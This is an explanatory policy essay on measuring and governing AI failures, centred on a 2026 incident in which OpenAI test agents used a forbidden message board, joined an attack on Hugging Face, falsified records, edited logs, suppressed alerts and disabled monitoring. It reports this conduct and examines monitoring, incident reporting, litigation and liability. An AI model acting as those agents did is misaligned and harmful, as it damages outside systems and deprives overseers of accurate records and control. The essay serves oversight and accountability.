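It is hard to say how many failures this was. About 1,200 agents used a forbidden channel, and 700 joined an attack. There were at least three outside victims, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions, besides Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another, unnamed service. The AI Incident Database covers the events at Hugging Face in a single entry.

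The 58% figure (700 of 1,200) leaves out every agent that never found the board, so it doesn't measure how often the model attacks outsiders. The investigators also found deliberately falsified records of actions in more than 7% of their transcripts. Most of the transcripts they reviewed came from one very unusual week, so that figure can't be generalized to the rest of the model's work.

### What a rate of one in a million means

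If *n* runs produce no serious failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, since 95% confidence leaves a one in 20 chance of error.) They therefore need three million clean runs to support a limit of one serious failure in a million. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need 4.7 million runs for the same claim.

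Ordinary use involves far more runs than that. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in a million suffered a serious failure each week, there would be 1,200 failures a week, or about 62,000 a year. Each user would have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of suffering one that year, so someone who knew 500 other users would probably not know a victim.

A company that recorded every failure would easily notice a rise from 1,200 a week to 1,400, because chance alone makes a count of 1,200 vary by only about 35 (its square root). But if only one failure in a hundred came to light, the known count would rise from 12 to 14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Outsiders who rely on news reports are in roughly this position, except that they don't know what fraction of the failures they are seeing.

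All these calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That was true of the doctors, because one man's lung cancer doesn't cause his colleague's, but not of OpenAI's agents, which passed discoveries and goals to one another. Suppose testers run three million tests in batches of a thousand, and the agents in a batch either all behave or all fail. The testers then have only 3,000 independent trials. If no batch fails, the results would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one batch in a thousand, a much weaker claim than one run in a million.

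Copies of a model can also fail together without communicating, because they have the same internal numbers and therefore the same flaws. Imagine one model that fails for one user in a million every week, and another that fails for every user in one week out of a million and otherwise works perfectly. Their average failure rates are the same. With 1.2 billion users, the first would fail for 1,200 people in its first week. The second would almost certainly look flawless for as long as anyone used it, so counting failures could not distinguish it from a safe model.

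Failures can cluster by task too. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI thinks the agents kept trying riskier and riskier approaches because they rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Testers who had used only solvable tasks might have seen almost nothing wrong.

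Failure rates also depend on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems while working on the hacking tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. That is encouraging for customers, but a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of what happens inside the company, where researchers may run stronger models with fewer safeguards. And if a model behaves differently when it has a great deal to gain, billions of everyday tasks may include very few that would reveal it.

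A rate can also go out of date quickly because developers replace their models within months, whereas Doll and Hill's successors followed smokers for fifty years. Even a single model changes as it trains. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the break-in. A good record early in that run would have been a poor guide to the model's later behaviour, and a stronger successor could differ more.

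### Who has to report an incident

Governments could supply some of the missing numbers by making companies report failures. California and the European Union do this for the most advanced models. Several governments and AI companies promised more sharing when they signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, but the declaration creates no legal duty.

| | California | European Union | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
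| What companies report | "Critical safety incidents", mostly ones that have already caused serious harm | "Serious incidents" and possible corrective measures | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signals of serious harm |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governments or other companies, with no named recipient |
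| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | "Timely", with no deadline |
| Published? | No, but an anonymised yearly summary begins in January 2027 | The reporting clause does not require it | No promise to publish incidents, only non-sensitive findings from evaluations |

California's law, known as SB 53, requires very little detail in incident reports. According to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the number of runs, so even a complete set of reports would not yield a failure rate. The yearly summary will combine the companies' reports, making it hard to compare developers.

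Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts these in confidence, along with incident reports from developers and the public. The summaries could matter more than the incident reports, since the break-in happened during internal use, but they contain the company's own judgement of the risk rather than a count of failures.

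The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of them requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

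Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the break-in met every part of this. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California's official count therefore included no incidents, even though about 700 AI agents had joined an attack on another company.

A spokesperson for the office said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, because a flood of trivial reports could hide the important ones. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a company must report an incident only after it knows how dangerous the incident was, even though reporting is meant to help people find that out. They suggest asking for a simple notice first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the emergency. They would also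 require reports of unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards even if nobody was hurt.

The European reporting duty has already applied to an incident that California's law did not cover. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the European Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether the company reported "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for such reports, and the law firm page act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report.

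Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had only 36 people when they took effect.

The Paris Call is broader in scope than California's law, but its commitments are much weaker. Its signatories "recognize the value of" sharing information about incidents and agree to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", a kind of early warning that California's definition leaves out. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models they control.

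Six countries and ten companies initially signed the Paris declaration on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's list the next day had nine countries and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the declaration set no shared limits on risk. A count of AI failures that left out Google and Meta would miss two of the largest developers.

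### What the break-in changed

Deaths undermine a safety claim when they come quickly, investigators can trace them to ordinary use of the product, and somebody counts them. The break-in caused no deaths, but the harm was quick, and outsiders could connect it to one company, partly because OpenAI disclosed its role. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

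The harm did not come from ordinary use, however, so an AI company could defend itself much as the makers of leaded gasoline and OxyContin did, by saying that only unreleased models with reduced safeguards attack people. OpenAI's hundredfold difference would support that claim. OpenAI did not argue this, but called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. The defence might be correct for today's products, but it would not help the outsiders whom an internal test had harmed.

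The break-in's effect on beliefs is hard to measure. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own soon after the break-in, and OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the break-in was only one of several reasons for alarm. Some politicians did not change their position. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California opposed a stricter state bill, SB 1047, and called the risks behind it "hypothetical". After the break-in, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal rules. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply.

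The company's practices changed more clearly. OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also paused some internal work with Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). The pause kept Astra off the market only briefly, since Gray Swan was ranking a public version by December.

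OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had not applied this monitoring to the test that led to the break-in, but it says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company tuned some of its monitoring after it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood could not check the estimate because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident.

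Rules have changed more slowly. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, but after the break-in the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November.

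Two days later Newsom's government released its recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout a model's development. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit AI that designs its own successors. The narrow definition of a reportable incident was still law when the proposals appeared. The EU's new powers took effect on the second anniversary of its AI Act and were not a response to the break-in.

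*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 was supposed to ease this by making companies produce evidence, but it did not require a report of the most revealing incident in its first year. The public learned about that incident from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure.

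### Will smaller failures give enough warning?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his AI safety job, expects people to have many chances to correct their mistakes. He argues in Transformer that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. Jan Leike of Anthropic likewise thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

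A calculation shows the appeal of this view. Suppose noticeable but survivable failures happen ten times as often as catastrophic ones, and both occur at random. The chance that a smaller failure comes first is 10 in 11, or about 91%. But one warning may not be enough to fix the problem. The chance of at least three before the first catastrophe is (10/11)³, or about 75%.

Those odds also hold only if small failures keep happening at the same rate as models improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, fears there will not be enough time to learn from mistakes before AI matches human abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to become especially likely as AI systems become more powerful than humans. They could then do many more things, including hide what they were doing. In that case, the failures people see now come from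 models too weak to conceal them, and visible failures could become rarer while the danger grew.

A falling count of incidents could therefore fit both views. Garriga-Alonso would expect it because developers had learned from earlier incidents, while a pessimist would suspect that models had learned not to get caught. The count would be more informative if testers secretly planted known failures among ordinary runs and checked how many the monitors caught. If the monitors caught 80% of the planted failures and also found 40 real ones, testers would estimate that there were about 50 real failures in total. That estimate works only if real failures are about as easy to find as planted ones, which a pessimist would dispute.

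The break-in gives some support to each side. The agents did limited damage, investigators reconstructed much of what happened, and OpenAI changed its practices within weeks. The agents seldom tried to deceive people, and the falsified records that METR and Redwood saw were easy to spot.

But OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening. An agent left the first note on an improvised message board on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity later that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July the security team rebuilt the affected system and wiped the board without realising its significance. The company then restarted its tests, and agents had a new board running by 8 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first note.

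Society could survive learning slowly about cigarettes, despite the terrible toll, because people died one at a time and everyone else could change course. Slow learning would not help after a failure that left nobody able to correct it. Even learning from survivable failures depends partly on records that the models can't alter. During the break-in, agents edited some of the activity logs they could reach, although they had worked out that investigators' transcripts came from elsewhere. METR and Redwood found no sign that the agents had changed the originals.

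## Documents, insiders and legal powers over AI companies

Outsiders needed decades of lawsuits to learn that people inside the cigarette companies had privately accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer. An AI company that announced it had solved alignment might also employ people who doubted the claim. AI researchers discuss their fears much more openly than tobacco chemists did, but the test results, incident records and internal arguments behind those fears mostly stay inside the companies.

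### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is also seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation.

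The size of that penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion.

As part of the investigation, OpenAI has already told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, about a third of the total at most. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of test runs.

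In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

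Nuisance law has a mixed record against manufacturers. Cities and counties in California used it to sue former makers of lead paint in 2000 and won a $305 million settlement in 2019. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because it ruled that nuisance law did not cover the sale of legal products. Bonta avoids part of that difficulty because he objects to OpenAI's own testing, not to what customers did with a product it sold.

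If the case survives, discovery could force OpenAI to hand over its internal messages and test records. A state can afford a long lawsuit, as Minnesota showed when it sued the tobacco companies. But the judge may seal trade secrets and details that would help someone copy the attack, and a settlement could end the case before a trial makes the rest public.

### The federal subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Investigators can use the marketing documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff recorded at the time, as Minnesota's lawyers did with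 the tobacco industry.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

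So far the public knows that the investigation exists but knows little about what it has found. Federal law exempts documents that companies supply to an FTC investigation from freedom of information requests. The documents may become public if the agency sues, but most could stay private if it closes the case or settles early.

The FTC's independence is also open to question. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The agency could have both good reasons and political reasons to investigate. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders judge the case without trusting either side's motives.

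### Private suits that have produced papers

Private plaintiffs have already obtained internal material from AI companies, much faster than smokers obtained it from tobacco companies. Authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in August 2024. Ten months later, a federal judge described in a ruling how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

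Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit laboratory into a business. In testimony in the case, made public in November 2025, co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023 that accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a consistent pattern of lying". Outsiders learned about this private leadership dispute within two years.

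The authors could sue because they owned the rights to the books, and Musk could sue because he had given OpenAI money. Neither case was about whether a model was safe, so the plaintiffs' lawyers had little reason to look for failed alignment tests.

In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits for people who said ChatGPT had harmed them or their relatives. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them when it should not. The Florida Attorney General likewise alleges that OpenAI disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and is trying to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

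These remain allegations until someone produces the warnings. If the warnings exist, they would help test the modest reading of "solved", that today's models behave well. They would be less useful for judging whether current methods can control models far more capable than GPT-4o.

### How the papers could stay hidden

A lawsuit normally needs an injured party, so if a company falsely claimed that alignment was solved, most people would have no case before anything had gone wrong.

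Shareholders are a partial exception. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors can sue over false statements in the document a company files for such a sale. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a company can be liable for an opinion in that document if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that made the opinion's basis misleading. A filing that said "We believe alignment is solved" could therefore lead to a dispute about what the company's researchers thought. The shareholders would still need to have lost money, and a company that had listed every danger in its filing would be harder to sue.

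AI companies have a better excuse for secrecy than cigarette makers had. Their training methods would be very valuable to competitors, and an account of how agents escaped a test could help people attack computers. A judge could let independent experts read these documents under confidentiality orders, but the public would have to rely on the experts' conclusions.

Customers may not reach a judge. OpenAI's terms have sent most disputes with American consumers to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case and the papers usually stay confidential. Those arbitration terms don't bind state attorneys general. Families who do get to court may settle on undisclosed terms, as several did with Character.AI and Google in January 2026 over harm to young people.

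Congress could also weaken the states' role. In November 2025 it was considering a provision that would override state laws on AI risks, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). This worry has a precedent in the federal law on cigarette warnings, which partly protected tobacco companies from smokers' claims.

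### Records that can run again

AI companies could leave much better evidence than tobacco companies did. Saved transcripts can show what a model did, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and whether anyone opened it. Training records can show which behaviour the developers rewarded.

A saved model is even more useful, because investigators can test the same model again, which they can't do with the mice from a 1953 smoking experiment. Suppose a company releases a model in March and a dangerous flaw appears in December. Investigators could run the tests that the company had available in March on the March version. If the flaw showed up at once, the company could no longer say that it was impossible to find before release, though this wouldn't prove that anyone had found it.

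All this depends on companies keeping their records. OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations.

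Privacy is a good reason to delete customers' chats, but a poor reason to delete records of a company's own safety tests. The cost of storage is also a weak reason. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after its agents gained access to outsiders' systems. If each transcript took up a megabyte, storing them all would cost about $9,600 a month at a monthly rate of two cents per gigabyte.

Existing rules cover only part of this material. California lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models calls for keeping safety documentation for ten years. Neither imposes a general duty to keep every test transcript. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models, and of models it uses heavily internally, for as long as the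 company exists. That promise does not cover every experimental model, and an experimental model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. But unless the company meant to keep missing electronic records from the other side, a judge cannot tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to it. A routine thirty-day deletion policy could destroy evidence before anyone had a reason to sue.

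Models can interfere with the records too. Boone reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. As a precaution, companies could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's records and deposit it with a court or regulator. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the records, and it reveals nothing about their contents. An investigator could later check whether the records had changed, but not whether the company had recorded everything.

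### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, though accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

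Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). No tobacco company allowed its head of research to say anything comparable in the 1950s. If Anthropic announced a year later that it had solved alignment, anyone could ask Hubinger what had changed.

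paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger, but Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei's proposal for slowing down did not involve halting training.

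David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit about a month later. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's view deserves some weight because he knew how the company presented its evidence to the public. But neither he nor Coxon published a large set of internal papers, so outsiders had their judgement without the records behind it.

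Anthropic faced a broader challenge on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers criticised it for racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic had said before the statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". METR's October judgement that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe is compatible with the statement, because a company can still make dangerous decisions about future models.

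OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October shows why employees might hesitate to go further. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *The Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on their colleagues (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). Outsiders would need to know what the information was to tell whether OpenAI was protecting its security or its reputation.

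### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures but leave large gaps.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed in Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Employees, former employees and contractors |
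| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Lawbreaking, security weaknesses and serious dangers to the public |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | The company or authorities, and the public in some circumstances | Regulators, Congress or the company |
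| Main gap | Most other staff, and disclosures to journalists or outside researchers | Dangers that break no EU rule | It would not directly protect leaks to the press |

As a pretraining researcher, Coxon would probably not have qualified for SB 53's protection, while Robinson would have had a stronger claim. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but an AI system can be dangerous even when no one has broken the law. If the three dismissed researchers did give information to a private safety group, SB 53 would not have protected that disclosure.

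The European rules are broader, because they also let a worker go to the public if the authorities fail to act or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But much of the most advanced AI work is done in California, where an employee dismissed by an American company could find it hard to rely on European law.

SB 53 and the European law both make retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. European employers must likewise justify their treatment of a worker who has reported a breach. But disputes can still last for years, as the misconduct proceedings over Herbert Needleman's lead research did, and compensation may come long after a dispute has consumed someone's working life.

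### Who could act before proof is complete?

The Environmental Protection Agency could restrict leaded gasoline because Congress had authorized it to act if it found that the fuel "will endanger" public health. No American agency has a comparable power designed for advanced AI, though the EU's AI Office comes closest to having one.

| Authority | What it can do before a disaster | Who must show what |
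|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks; the office needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to require extra safeguards |
| California attorney general | Enforce companies' published safety plans, and ask a judge to stop a nuisance | The state must prove the violation or nuisance |
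| FTC | Sue over deceptive claims, or practices likely to cause substantial injury | The FTC must prove its case, but companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising |

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a very powerful model can break the law by failing to assess the model's risks properly, even if the model has hurt nobody. That moves some of the burden of proof to the manufacturer, as Joseph Aub wanted for leaded gasoline in 1925. But the developer doesn't need approval from the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the office has less power over a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

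New European liability rules also shift some of the burden of proof to manufacturers. They are due to apply to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Such rules would have helped the early smokers, but claimants must still have been harmed before they can sue.

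American law places more requirements on a company that makes a safety claim than on one that stays silent. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer advertised that alignment was solved, regulators could ask for the evidence without waiting for a catastrophe. The developer could avoid much of this scrutiny by calling its methods "promising" while continuing to build.

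The federal government has also tried to act without a new law. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that companies must immediately report and fix incidents. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for refusing.

Robinson wants AI laboratories to operate with the care of nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A nuclear plant's operator must satisfy a regulator before starting the reactor. The case for applying such a rule to AI rests on Judge Wright's reasoning in the leaded gasoline case that a worse harm justifies acting at a lower probability, and an irreversible AI failure would be the worst harm.

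Regulators would find it hard to decide what proof of safety a licence should require. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave far better than anyone can predict how a model more capable than people will behave. If regulators demanded proof that no existing method could supply, the licence requirement would amount to a ban, which they might think justified but should acknowledge openly. If they accepted weak evidence, a licence could give a false claim official support, as the 1926 committee's report did for leaded gasoline. A workable rule might start with the largest new models and require developers to show outside testers that their safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. Testers can measure that more directly than a model's intentions.

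### Could another industry play the carmakers' part?

Lead producers lost their most important allies when carmakers adopted catalytic converters, which leaded fuel would ruin. AI developers could lose allies in a similar way if unsafe models began to cost another industry money.

Insurers could charge careless developers more, but they are better at pricing ordinary accidents than catastrophes. If an AI failure had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. An insurer with $50 billion could pay no more than that, and the remaining $950 billion of damage would fall on everyone else. The insurer would therefore need to charge only $500 million a year to cover its own expected loss.

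The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, so in 1957 Congress added public money and limited the industry's liability. In 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI risks from some of their policies. Those requests are something of a warning, but an insurer that refuses to cover a risk loses its reason to investigate it.

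Business customers have more influence over everyday behaviour. A bank can refuse to use an agent that falsifies records, and can demand test results and an independent audit before signing a contract. But its interest mostly ends with the product it buys. It might be happy with a reliable public model while the developer ran a much more dangerous one internally.

Rival developers have the skill to find each other's flaws and a commercial reason to publicise them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results. But they use similar methods, so a company that proved its rival's approach could not control superhuman models might discredit its own approach too. A developer that had fallen behind would have less to lose, as Liggett did when it broke with the larger cigarette makers.

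The businesses that rogue agents attack may be the closest match to the carmakers, who turned against lead when pollution limits gave them a reason to. Hugging Face and Modal Labs host other people's code and data, and their customers will leave if AI agents keep breaking in. They could press for secure test environments, compensation and prompt warnings without settling any argument about superintelligence. But some depend on AI developers for business, so they may hesitate to complain. A law that made developers pay automatically for damage their agents caused could give these companies a similar reason to speak up.
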